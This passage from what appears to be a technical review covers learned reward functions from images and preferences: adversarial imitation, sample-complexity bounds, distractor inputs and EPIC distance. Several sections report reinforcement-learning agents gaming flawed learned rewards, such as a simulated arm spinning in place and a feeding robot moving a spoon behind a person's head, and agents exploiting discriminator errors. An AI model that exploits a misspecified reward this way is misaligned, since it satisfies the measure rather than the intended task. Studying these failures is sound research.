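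The experimenters had computed the true reward from the ready-made features, so the raw-input network could at best match the performance those features gave. Wulfmeier and colleagues expected learned features to matter more with real images, where summarising the picture by hand loses information, but they did not test this. Their raw input was also a map with labelled objects, which is much simpler than a camera image.

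The method has to predict how often the agent will visit every state, and repeat this prediction after each update. This is feasible for 1,024 cells with known rules of movement, but not for Atari screens.

### A discriminator as the reward

Adversarial methods avoid this calculation by letting the agent play and looking at where it goes. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a given state and action came from the expert. The agent gets more reward the more expert-like its behaviour appears, so it changes its policy to fool the discriminator, which then trains again on the new behaviour. Ho and Ermon introduced this scheme in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, gives its reward as

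$$r(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

A step that the discriminator finds 90% likely to be the expert's earns 2.3, and a step at 50% earns 0.69.

If the agent ends up imitating the expert perfectly, the discriminator can only guess, and D is 0.5 everywhere. The agent has then learned the behaviour, but the discriminator is worthless as a reward for training anyone else. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by building the agent's own policy into the discriminator:

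$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Only f is learned, and π(a|s) is the agent's current probability of choosing action a. At the end of training D is still 0.5, but this now requires e^f to equal the expert's probability for the action. If the expert goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, f is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, so f still reflects the expert's preference.

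This f rewards actions that were right in the training environment but may be wrong elsewhere. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a potential-based shaping term and a reward that depends only on the state, and kept only the reward. They proved that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment has no randomness, and its states are sufficiently connected. In one experiment, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130, and one trained on the true reward scored 316. The policy that GAIL had learned with four working legs scored −59. All these tests used physical quantities as input, not images.

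### Why images make the discriminator's task too easy

A discriminator can use any difference between expert and agent, including ones irrelevant to the task. A dozen physical quantities contain few irrelevant differences, but an image has thousands of pixels, and the lighting, the background or a scratch on the table may be enough to tell the two apart. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, called such spurious associations a critical vulnerability of the approach and restricted the discriminator's training to prevent them.

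In an experiment in *SeMAIL* (2023), the expert and the agent both controlled a simulated running cheetah, but with different videos playing in the background. With an older method that kept the whole image, the discriminator gave the agent's behaviour a probability near zero. Under the GAIL formula, a probability of 0.001 earns a reward of 0.001, so the agent gets almost nothing whether it runs or falls over and can't learn which is better. *SeMAIL* separates the cheetah's body from the rest of the image and shows the discriminator only the body. This raised the probability to nearly 0.5, and the reward could then guide the agent.

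Even identical backgrounds do not solve the problem, because the discriminator can memorise the few expert screens it has. When Tucker and colleagues added convolutional networks to the method of Fu and colleagues, this baseline, CNN-AIRL, never did better than random play on Atari games. They then had the discriminator compare the expert with many recent rounds of the agent's play instead of only the latest, rescaled the rewards after each update to stop them from drifting, and added the option of giving the discriminator a compressed version of the screen while the agent still saw the full image.

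Tucker and colleagues compressed the images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. Ordinary autoencoders often left out the ball in *Pong*, since a missing ball changes only a few pixels and hardly affects the average error. Because simple games have few colours, Tucker and colleagues designed their autoencoder to assign each pixel to one of a few classes, roughly one per type of object. Its reconstructions showed the ball much more sharply.

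The best variants, trained on eight expert games, came close to the expert's performance in *Catcher*, in which a paddle catches falling blocks. In *Enduro*, the baseline scored zero, and the improved variants scored some points but stayed far below the expert's 400 or more. Their agents learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

Most of the gain came from the extra data. Compression made no difference in *Catcher*, although the paper's discussion describes a substantial improvement from it. Compression did reduce memorising. A discriminator that has memorised its demonstrations will classify new screens from the same expert as the agent's. In *Enduro* this happened less often with about 1,000 compressed frames than with 16 times as many raw ones. The policies did not improve as much, so memorising can't have been the only problem.

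Cai, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Level Atari Imitation Learning from Demonstrations Only*, argued that an autoencoder keeps the wrong things because it has no information about whether the expert or the agent was playing. Their method, HashReward, compresses each screen into a short code of elements close to −1 or +1. The code has to allow a rough reconstruction of the screen. Two screens from the same player should also get similar codes, and screens from different players should get different ones. The code keeps changing as the discriminator trains.

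Cai and colleagues recorded 20 expert games for each of ten Atari titles. These are the true scores for half of them, averaged over three runs:

| Game | Random play | GAIL on raw screens | GAIL with autoencoder | HashReward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.4 | 26.8 | 26.1 | 84.7 | 95.7 |
| Q\*bert | 163 | 3,634 | 1,126 | 4,554 | 4,750 |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 67.7 | 144.4 |
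| Enduro | 0 | 26.5 | 70.0 | 219.9 | 469.9 |
| Pong | −20.2 | −18.4 | −14.6 | −5.3 | 21.0 |

HashReward was a clear advance, but its performance was "expert-level" in only some of the games. It reached less than half the expert's score in *Breakout* and *Enduro*, and it lost at *Pong*. Adding only an autoencoder to GAIL lowered the score in seven of the ten games.

The learned rewards in *Pong* suggest why HashReward did better. With GAIL on raw screens, the agent's learned reward stayed flat even as its true score improved, because the discriminator could always distinguish the agent from the expert. With binary codes that took no account of who was playing, the discriminator could not distinguish them at all, so the learned reward was just as useless. HashReward's learned reward rose along with the true score.

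### More recent methods

Discriminators are still in use. *TAD* (2026) uses one to train vision-language-action policies, networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It keeps the reward fixed during each policy update, and it warns that the discriminator's accuracy can diverge from the policy's success at the task.

The discriminator's input has changed more. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, describes methods that score separate patches of the image, since a single score for the whole frame discards much of the detail. Other methods in the survey compare expert and agent in a learned compressed space, or use a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, as the discriminator. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) learns its compressed space by predicting how well the expert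 and the agent will do, which favors features that keep the ball and drop the background. Stacking several frames and randomly altering the images during training made this work well without a more elaborate compression method.

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) uses an energy-based reward instead of one from a discriminator. The researchers argue that a discriminator's reward changes constantly and can mislead the agent. To test this, they froze a policy, kept training its discriminator, and found that the rewards for the unchanged behaviour were unstable.

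Inverse reinforcement learning can also learn from pixels without a discriminator. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, which also shows where the demonstrations leave the reward uncertain. They do this mainly by learning Q-values, which give the return an agent can expect after a particular action if it acts optimally from then on. They describe theirs as the first such Bayesian method to train on raw pixels, and tested it on two Atari games and some simpler tasks.

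*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes another line of work, in which reward models estimate from images how far a task has advanced, or whether it is complete, instead of trying to explain the demonstrator's behaviour. A robot that folds a shirt differently from the person who demonstrated it can still get a high score from such a model, whereas a discriminator would penalise the difference.

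## How does a larger input affect data needs and generalisation?

More inputs usually mean more weights to estimate from the same number of human answers. For linear rewards, theory describes fairly exactly how this increases the data needed. Theory is less useful for predicting whether a reward will still work when the situation changes. The evidence on that comes mostly from small experiments in which researchers varied the input or the training method.

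### The cost of each extra input

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) worked out how close the Bradley-Terry fit gets to the true reward after n comparisons. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that raters choose with exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The feature and weight vectors must have bounded norm, and the weights must sum to zero, which helps make the right answer unique.

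Let x_i be the difference between the feature lists of the two options in comparison i, w the true weights and ŵ the fitted ones. If the comparisons vary enough to pin down every weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat w\cdot x_i - w\cdot x_i\big)^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the pairs that raters compared. Roughly speaking, randomness in the raters' answers gives each weight a squared error of 1/n, and the errors from all d weights add up.

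The constant C contains a factor of about 26 if no reward can exceed 1 in size, and about 23,000 if rewards can reach 5. When two rewards are that far apart, the answers are nearly unanimous, so they reveal little about the size of the gap.

If C is set to 1 and the δ term is ignored, reducing the error to 0.01 would take 1,300 comparisons for Reacher, which has 13 inputs. It would take 2.8 million for four Atari screens, which together have 28,224 inputs. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons per game.

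Zhu and colleagues give a still weaker guarantee for learning from demonstrations. Their bound for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is again proportional to d/n, but also to the square of the number of possible trajectories from a starting state. They expect that a better analysis could reduce this second factor.

### When only a few inputs matter

No method can guarantee a better rate than d/n without further assumptions. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, add the assumption that only k of the d weights differ from zero. Someone choosing a phone, for instance, may care about the price and the camera and ignore where it was made. The best achievable error then grows as

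$$\frac{k\,\log(d/k)}{n}$$

With d = 28,224 and k = 5, the numerator is about 43 instead of 28,224, so the same accuracy takes about 650 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants. For Reacher, with 13 inputs of which five matter, the numerator falls only from 13 to about 5. Adding irrelevant inputs also increases the number of comparisons needed only slightly. Doubling the number of pixels would add 28,224 to the first numerator and about 3.5 to the second.

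The logarithm arises because the learner has to find out which inputs matter. There are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose five inputs from 28,224. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so it can at best halve the number of candidates. Identifying the right five therefore takes at least 67 comparisons, even before estimating their weights.

Yao and colleagues prove that trying every possible set of k inputs and keeping the best fit can reach this rate. Their proof assumes a linear reward and known features, as in Zhu and colleagues, and that no small group of features is redundant in the compared pairs. In the example, this search would require 10²⁰ fits, which is infeasible. The practical substitute adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and does not require knowing k. Its error scales as k log(d)/n, so the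 numerator in the example is 51 instead of 43.

This guarantee needs the stronger condition that the features are not nearly interchangeable in the data. Without it, Yao and colleagues can only guarantee the square root of that rate, so halving the error takes four times as much data instead of twice. Game screens probably don't meet this condition, since neighbouring pixels usually have the same colour.

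The raw count d can also overstate the difficulty. The lower limit that Yao and colleagues prove depends on how many independent directions the compared pairs differ in, so pixels that stay black in every clip don't raise it.

They also tested the penalty on reward models for text. In one test they froze a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and fitted only a final layer of 2,048 weights to people's choices between two answers. The penalty raised accuracy on unseen pairs by at least 3%. On one dataset it kept about 4.5% of the weights with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. When they trained the whole network instead, the gain was 0.9%.

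### Why this is no forecast for pixels

Training an Atari reward would realistically take more than 43 comparisons. The constants alone make that number too low, since the upper bound from Yao and colleagues multiplies it by about 1,300 even when rewards differ by at most 1.

The bigger problem is that the true reward is not a weighted sum of five pixels. The ball in *Pong* can be almost anywhere on the screen, so nearly every pixel matters some of the time. The reward depends on a few quantities, such as the ball's position, but these are not among the inputs.

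Both papers take the features as fixed and known, but the Atari network of Christiano and colleagues learns its features from the same comparisons. Neither 28,224 nor 64 is therefore the right value of d in the formula. The 64 is the number of outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, which are usually what "features" means for a neural network.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that existing theory on classification with deep networks does not directly apply to reward models. That theory allows the probability of a choice to be any function of the pair, whereas a reward model must score both options with the same network and compare the scores. In practice, the Atari networks learned usable rewards for several games even though they had over ten times as many weights as comparisons, so the number of weights would have been a poor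 guide to how much data they needed.

The error in these theorems is also measured only on pairs like those that raters compared. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the fitted reward becomes accurate by this measure, yet the policy that picks the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. This is because the policy picks a rarely compared action whose estimate happens to be far too high. In this example, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

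### Which coordinates the input uses

An experiment with three sets of features shows that the number of features alone determines little. *Modeling the Development of Infant Imitation using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tekden, Ugur and colleagues, 2018) simulates a hand reaching for a target on an 8 by 8 grid. Each move carries a penalty of 10 on a normal cell and 30 on a rough one. The rough patch is always just below the target, so it moves with the target. A demonstrator who knows these penalties usually goes around the patch.

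The learner got 100 demonstrations with the target in one fixed cell and fitted a linear reward by the maximum-entropy method. Tekden and colleagues repeated this with three inputs:

- 1 number, which records whether the hand is on the target.
- 65 numbers, which add the hand's position on the grid, with one number per cell.
- 129 numbers, which add the hand's position relative to the target, again with one number per cell.

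They then computed the best policy for each learned reward and scored it with the true costs. With the target in its original cell and 32 random starts, the policy from the single input did badly. That input could not represent the rough patch, so the hand went straight through it. The policies from the two larger sets came close to the demonstrator's.

The ranking changed when the three rewards were tested with new target positions, over 1,024 combinations of hand and target. The 65-input reward, almost perfect before, was now the worst. The 129-input reward had the best average, but its results varied widely and some paths were still poor. Performance fell from 1 input to 65 and rose again at 129, whereas it should have changed steadily in one direction if the number of inputs were what mattered.

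Giving every cell its own weight amounts to learning a map of the training grid. When the target moves two cells to the right, the rough patch moves with it, but the map still penalises the old cells. Weights on position relative to the target move with it, so a penalty for being just below the target still applies to the correct cell.

The 129-input reward did not fully recover because it also kept the old map of absolute positions. While the target stays in one cell, absolute and relative position carry nearly the same information. If the target is always at (4,5), a hand at (4,3) is always two cells below it. Two inputs that always have the same value get the same gradient, so fitting does not give more weight to the one that will still be right when the target moves. Tekden and colleagues found that the absolute positions had kept considerable weight, and thought the conflict between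 the two kinds of position probably caused the poor paths. A few demonstrations with the target elsewhere could have separated the two, whereas more with the same target would not have helped.

### States only, or states and actions

Even a single extra input can stop a reward from transferring to new dynamics. Fu and colleagues tested this on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in state 0 and 0 elsewhere. They used their adversarial method, AIRL, to learn one reward that depended only on the state and another that depended on both state and action. The state-only reward matched the true reward up to a constant. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The policies trained on the state-only reward were optimal, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing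 actions at random.

An agent is in a hall with two doors. Door A leads to a room where the agent earns 1 per step forever, and door B leads to a room where it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first room is worth 10 and the hall is worth 9. An expert always takes door A. One state-action reward that fits this behaviour gives 0 for door A, −9 for door B, and 0 for every action in either room. These rewards are advantages, which measure how much worse an action is than the best one available.

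If the two rooms are then swapped, the learned reward still favours door A, so the agent walks into the empty room and stays there. A reward that depends only on the place cannot fail in this way. For door A to be the right choice in training, such a reward must be higher in the good room than in the empty one, which makes door B the right choice after the swap.

The advantages are the true reward plus potential-based shaping, where each state's potential is its value. Shaping normally still works when the dynamics change, because the bonus depends on the state the agent reaches. But a reward that takes only the current state and action cannot depend on the next state. The fitted rewards therefore reflect where each action led in training, and they are wrong once the doors lead elsewhere.

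Fu and colleagues also proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under every possible dynamics must depend only on the state too. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) likewise argues that state-only rewards are less sensitive to the dynamics in the demonstrations, which matters in areas such as driving and healthcare, where the expert and learner may face different dynamics.

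A state-only reward ignores the action, so it cannot express terms such as Reacher's torque penalty. On a simulated running cheetah, with no change between training and test, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action version. The state-only version also scored lower on three other tasks, but by much less.

Another option is to keep the action and collect demonstrations under more than one set of dynamics. In the door example, if the expert takes door A before the swap and door B after it, the demonstrations rule out the reward that simply favours door A. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which demonstrations from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics yield a reward that transfers to any dynamics. With one expert, its guarantee covers only small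 changes in dynamics.

Expert demonstrations are hard to obtain, so it helps to choose the dynamics well. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks those that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Its error guarantee improves with more data at a rate that does not depend on the number of available dynamics, and in the paper's experiments it needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

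### The same input with a different training objective

A state-only input does not guarantee transfer either. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods that all learned a state-only reward with a neural network, so they differed mainly in what training optimised.

Maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL, raise the reward where the expert went and lower it where the agent goes instead. With a flexible network, this can produce a narrow ridge of high reward along the demonstrated paths and nearly uniform low reward everywhere else. BC-IRL judges the reward by the policy it produces:

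1. The agent acts in the environment, and reinforcement learning updates its policy on the current reward.
2. The program compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states and computes the squared difference.
3. It differentiates this error through the policy update, to find out how a change in the reward would have brought the policy closer to the expert.
4. It adjusts the reward accordingly and returns to step 1.

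The policy update in step 1 uses every state the agent visited while exploring, so BC-IRL also trains the reward on states the expert never visited.

In a simple test, a point had to move to the centre of a plane, and the four demonstrations started from the four corners. The AIRL reward formed an X along these paths, while the BC-IRL reward rose towards the centre from every side. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points that did not overlap with the old ones. The BC-IRL policies ended 0.04 from the goal on average and the AIRL policies 0.53, though with large differences between runs. With three times as much training, the AIRL policies ended 0.08 from the goal. The AIRL reward peaks in about the right place, but away from the arms of the X it gives the agent almost no guidance on how to get there.

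A simulated robot arm gave a harder test. It had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a goal, and the 100 demonstrations used goals from a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. Szot and colleagues then drew goals from larger cubes. They either trained a new policy on the learned reward or reused the old policy unchanged. These are the success rates:

| Side of the cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Old BC-IRL policy | Old AIRL policy |
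|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% |

The two methods were nearly equal in the original cube, at 100% and 96%, so testing only there would not have revealed the difference. In the largest cube, the AIRL reward was no better than reusing its old policy. The averages come from three runs, and the 76% has a standard deviation of 16 points.

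The number of demonstrations made little difference. With 5 instead of 100, success in the largest cube was 69% for BC-IRL and 42% for AIRL. All the demonstrations came from the same small region, so extra ones added little information about what to do outside it.

The advantage of BC-IRL was less clear when the point had to get around an obstacle. From new starting points, its policies ended 0.79 from the goal, compared with 0.83 for an exact version of the maximum-entropy method, but results varied between BC-IRL runs by far more than this difference. All of these tests used low-dimensional states, so they do not show whether the method would work on images.

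*BC-IRL* also compares its learned reward with two hand-written rewards on the obstacle task. One gave a reward only for reaching the goal, and it failed because the policy never got closer to the goal. The other rewarded each step's reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, and it trained better policies than the BC-IRL reward did. A distance-based reward depends only on distance to the goal, so it gives guidance even in places no demonstration covered.

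## What happens when irrelevant inputs are included?

An irrelevant input does no harm if its weight in the learned reward is zero. But comparisons can't push the weight to zero when the input always rises and falls with something that matters.

In a made-up example, a robot arm's true reward is its progress towards a target, x, but the learned reward function also receives the arm's spin speed, z. The two are equal in every training clip, so the answers can only determine the sum of their weights, say 1. Regularisation, here a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights, then determines how that sum is split. Weights of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1² + 0² = 1, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the fit gives each input a weight of 0.5.

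Unseen clips from the same source also have x equal to z, so the learned reward matches the true one on all of them and its test accuracy is 100%. But reaching the target (x = 1, z = 1) scores 1 and spinning in place (x = 0, z = 10) scores 5, so an agent trained on this reward learns to spin. Penalising the absolute values of the weights, as Yao and colleagues did, would not reliably prevent this, because weights of 1 and 0 incur the same penalty as weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

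### Three simulated robots

Tien and colleagues produced failures of this kind in three simulated tasks. Besides Reacher, they used *Feeding*, in which a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and *Itch Scratching*, in which it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task they trained an expert on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 recordings, from skilled to aimless. A program used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs of recordings without error. A neural network learned a reward from these labels, and a new policy trained on that reward for a million steps.

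The test pairs came from 60 separate recordings. The success rates are averages over three runs:

| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the other two tasks, as in Reacher, the worse policy scored higher under the learned reward (277 against 124 in Feeding), so the rewards themselves were wrong.

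The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In some test clips, the learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below an arm at the target, but the training data had no arm spinning that fast. In Itch Scratching, the learned reward put too much weight on the commands to two of the joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

More data of the same kind didn't reliably help. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but in Itch Scratching it stayed near zero. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, while the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. *HalfCheetah*, a simulated running robot, was a partial exception. The learned reward was misidentified with 780 comparisons but roughly aligned with the true reward with 7,140 or more. The true reward there is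 mostly forward speed, which is one of the inputs.

### Removing the distractors

Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs are distractors: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the joint speeds. Tien and colleagues removed them a few at a time. The arm's performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors left in, and removing all eight improved it drastically. Test accuracy also rose, but only slightly. The comparisons therefore contained some evidence against the distractors, but the network could rely on them and still be almost as accurate.

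A sensitivity test measured how much the learned reward changed when each input changed slightly. The joint speeds had a small positive effect, because faster arms had slightly higher rewards in the training data. But an arm can spin very fast, and a small weight multiplied by a huge speed gives a large reward. The network also had the wrong sign on the vertical gap to the target and on one of the two torques.

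Feeding was an exception, where removing distractors brought no clear benefit. The main error involved a causal feature, the gap between spoon and mouth. In most recordings the spoon approaches from the front, so the gap nearly always has the same sign, and moving the spoon towards the back of the head brings it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of a small distance. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing the gap from the input would not solve this, because a good reward function depends on it.

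### Close on the training data, far on the agent's

Gleave and colleagues proposed a finer measure than test accuracy, the EPIC distance (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions directly without training a policy. It first removes any potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy. With a state S, an action A and a next state S′ drawn independently at random, each reward R becomes

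$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

If shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the second term changes by −γΦ(s′) and the third by +Φ(s), plus constants that cancel across the formula. The formula therefore gives the same result for two rewards that differ only by shaping.

The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation is unaffected by scale, so doubling a reward makes no difference. The distance is

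$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The distance between the learned and true rewards depends heavily on the coverage distribution. In the spinning example, the two rewards are equal on all the training clips, so their distance on those clips is 0. But the target has a true reward of 1 and a learned reward of 1, while spinning has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 5. If the distribution covers only transitions to these two outcomes, which are the ones the agent chooses between, the same two functions have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1.

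Tien and colleagues tested how the size of the reward network affects how closely the learned reward matches the true one. On the data used for reward learning, a network with three hidden layers of 256 units was slightly closer to the true reward than one with layers of 128 and 64 units, with a distance of 0.210 against 0.233. On the data the agent produced during training, the larger network was further away, at 0.707 against 0.598. A distance of 0.707 means zero correlation, so the larger network's reward was no guide to the true one in the situations the agent reached.

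Larger networks didn't reliably improve behaviour either. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much true return an agent loses by optimising the learned reward. For finite sets of states and actions, the loss is at most

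$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where R is the true reward and ‖R‖₂ measures its size. K has to be large enough that K times the probability of any transition in the coverage distribution is at least its probability under either optimal policy, at any time step. If fast spinning is 1,000 times rarer in the coverage data than in the agent's behaviour, K is at least 1,000. If the data contain no fast spinning at all, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply. A small distance on the training clips is therefore no guarantee for an agent that leaves them.

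Computing the distance to the true reward also requires knowing that reward, which is rarely possible outside experiments. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since rewards that agree are more likely to be right. But agreement is weak evidence if the rewards were all learned from recordings with the same coincidence.

### Errors in the answers

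The main experiments used perfect labels. Because human labels are imperfect, Tien and colleagues also tried four kinds of imperfect rater: one whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, one who gives less weight to the early part of a clip, one who skips pairs in which both clips are bad, and one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies got much worse. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy (accuracy on pairs held out during training) led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

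The Bradley-Terry rater mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Skalse and colleagues showed that such errors are informative if data is unlimited and the learner considers every possible reward. Here, adding comparisons with the same share of errors seemed to make the policy worse, and errors combined with distractors did more damage than either alone. One plausible reason is that extra inputs give the network more ways to fit the wrong labels.

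The order of the EPIC distances again reversed between the two sets of data, but the differences were small. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was 0.136 from the true reward on the training data, compared with 0.165 for perfect labels. On the agent's data, the distances were 0.164 for noisy labels and 0.130 for perfect labels. All four correspond to correlations of about 0.95 to 0.97, so this is much weaker evidence than the network-size result.

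Real labeling mistakes may also depend on what the clips show. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method designed to handle wrong labels and found that these mistakes were often hard to detect, because such algorithms mostly assume errors are equally likely for all clips.

### Inputs that are pure noise

Distractors can do harm even if they have no real correlation with the reward. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, added random numbers to the state of several simulated robots. They trained one of these, a running cheetah with 17 real inputs, using PEBBLE, an established method for learning from comparisons, and 1,000 answers from a simulated rater. The average return was 765 without noise, 678 when half the inputs were random, 238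 when 90% were random and 109 when 95% were random. With 90% noise, increasing the number of answers to 10,000 raised the return only to 277.

The random numbers also went into the agent's policy, so the reward does not account for all the damage. R2N, the method Muslimani and colleagues propose, cuts 80% of the connections from the inputs to each network. At regular intervals, it removes some of the weakest remaining connections and adds the same number where the gradient is largest. R2N raised the return from 238 to 385 at 90% noise. Using it only on the agent's networks gave a return of 327, and using it only on the reward network gave 265, so much of the damage seems to have come through the agent.

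Penalizing the absolute values of the reward network's weights gave 240, no real improvement over 238. The guarantees for such penalties cover linear rewards, but this network was deep, and the agent still received all the noise.

### From state variables to images

All the inputs in these experiments were state variables. A screen has far more irrelevant content, such as the score display that Christiano and colleagues blacked out, so it is reasonable to expect the same problem with pixels. However, neither Tien and colleagues nor Muslimani and colleagues tested this inference.

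Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, did test it. A simulated robot faces a red cube and a blue cube and has to handle the larger one. During training the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. For the test, the experimenters swapped the colours. The reward network received either a list that included each cube's colour, size and position, or an image of 128 by 128 pixels. These are the accuracies of ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards, each trained on one task:

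| Task | State, usual colours | State, swapped | Image, usual colours | Image, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

An accuracy of 5.3% means the reward nearly always favoured the smaller cube, because it now had the familiar colour. In another test, where floor colour was the misleading cue, the accuracy of image-based rewards fell to 23.3% and 11.3% after the swap.

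The state-based and image-based results in the table differ in more than the type of input. The state-based rewards were trained on 1,000 pairs of four-step clips and the image-based rewards on 500 pairs of 64-step clips, and different controllers produced the clips. Colour and size also agreed in every training pair, so the networks could fit the answers equally well using either one. The test shows that the networks trained on images often relied on colour. For images, Hwang and colleagues report only accuracy, not how an agent trained on the reward behaves.

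Reward models for text have a similar problem with answer length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives the example of mathematical tasks, where changing only the length of a solution can substantially change its predicted reward even though the solution is no better. The paper's method is meant to filter such information out of the model's internal representation before computing the reward.

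### What helps

If someone knows that an input is irrelevant, the simplest fix is to delete it, as in Reacher. Otherwise, the data must include cases where the input doesn't coincide with what the rater prefers. In the spinning example, a single comparison between reaching the target and spinning in place would help a lot. Under the learned reward, the rater has only a 2% chance of choosing the target, so when the rater does choose it, the large penalty lowers the weight on spin speed.

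The cube experiment supports this. When Hwang and colleagues trained one image-based reward on all four tasks, so that the larger cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue, average accuracy after the swap rose from 32% to 71%. Training on all four tasks also quadrupled the data, so variety may not explain the whole increase. But in a two-task version with state inputs, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy on Pick only from 57% to 69%.

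Comparisons of the agent's own behaviour should provide the missing cases, and Christiano and colleagues relied on them in their Atari games. But they were not enough in a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, the team added comparisons with ten new recordings of the latest policy, then trained the reward and policy further. The policy still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low.

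They also tried to keep the agent near the training data by penalising unfamiliar behaviour. The penalty came from a discriminator trained beforehand to tell the training data from the agent's. Performance got even worse. The discriminator stayed fixed while the agent trained, and the agent appeared to exploit errors in both the discriminator and the reward.

When the recordings are fixed in advance, the learner can still choose which ones to ask about. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid tasks for this setting. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Good recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the misleading cue is the usual position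 of the goal or the usual colour of a key.

The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of recordings. It picks the recording whose place in the ranking should reveal most about the reward network's weights, then asks the rater to compare it with others on the list until its place is clear. The program can infer the remaining comparisons from the order of the list. Sorting 30 recordings this way takes at most about 120 questions and gives an answer for all 435 pairs.

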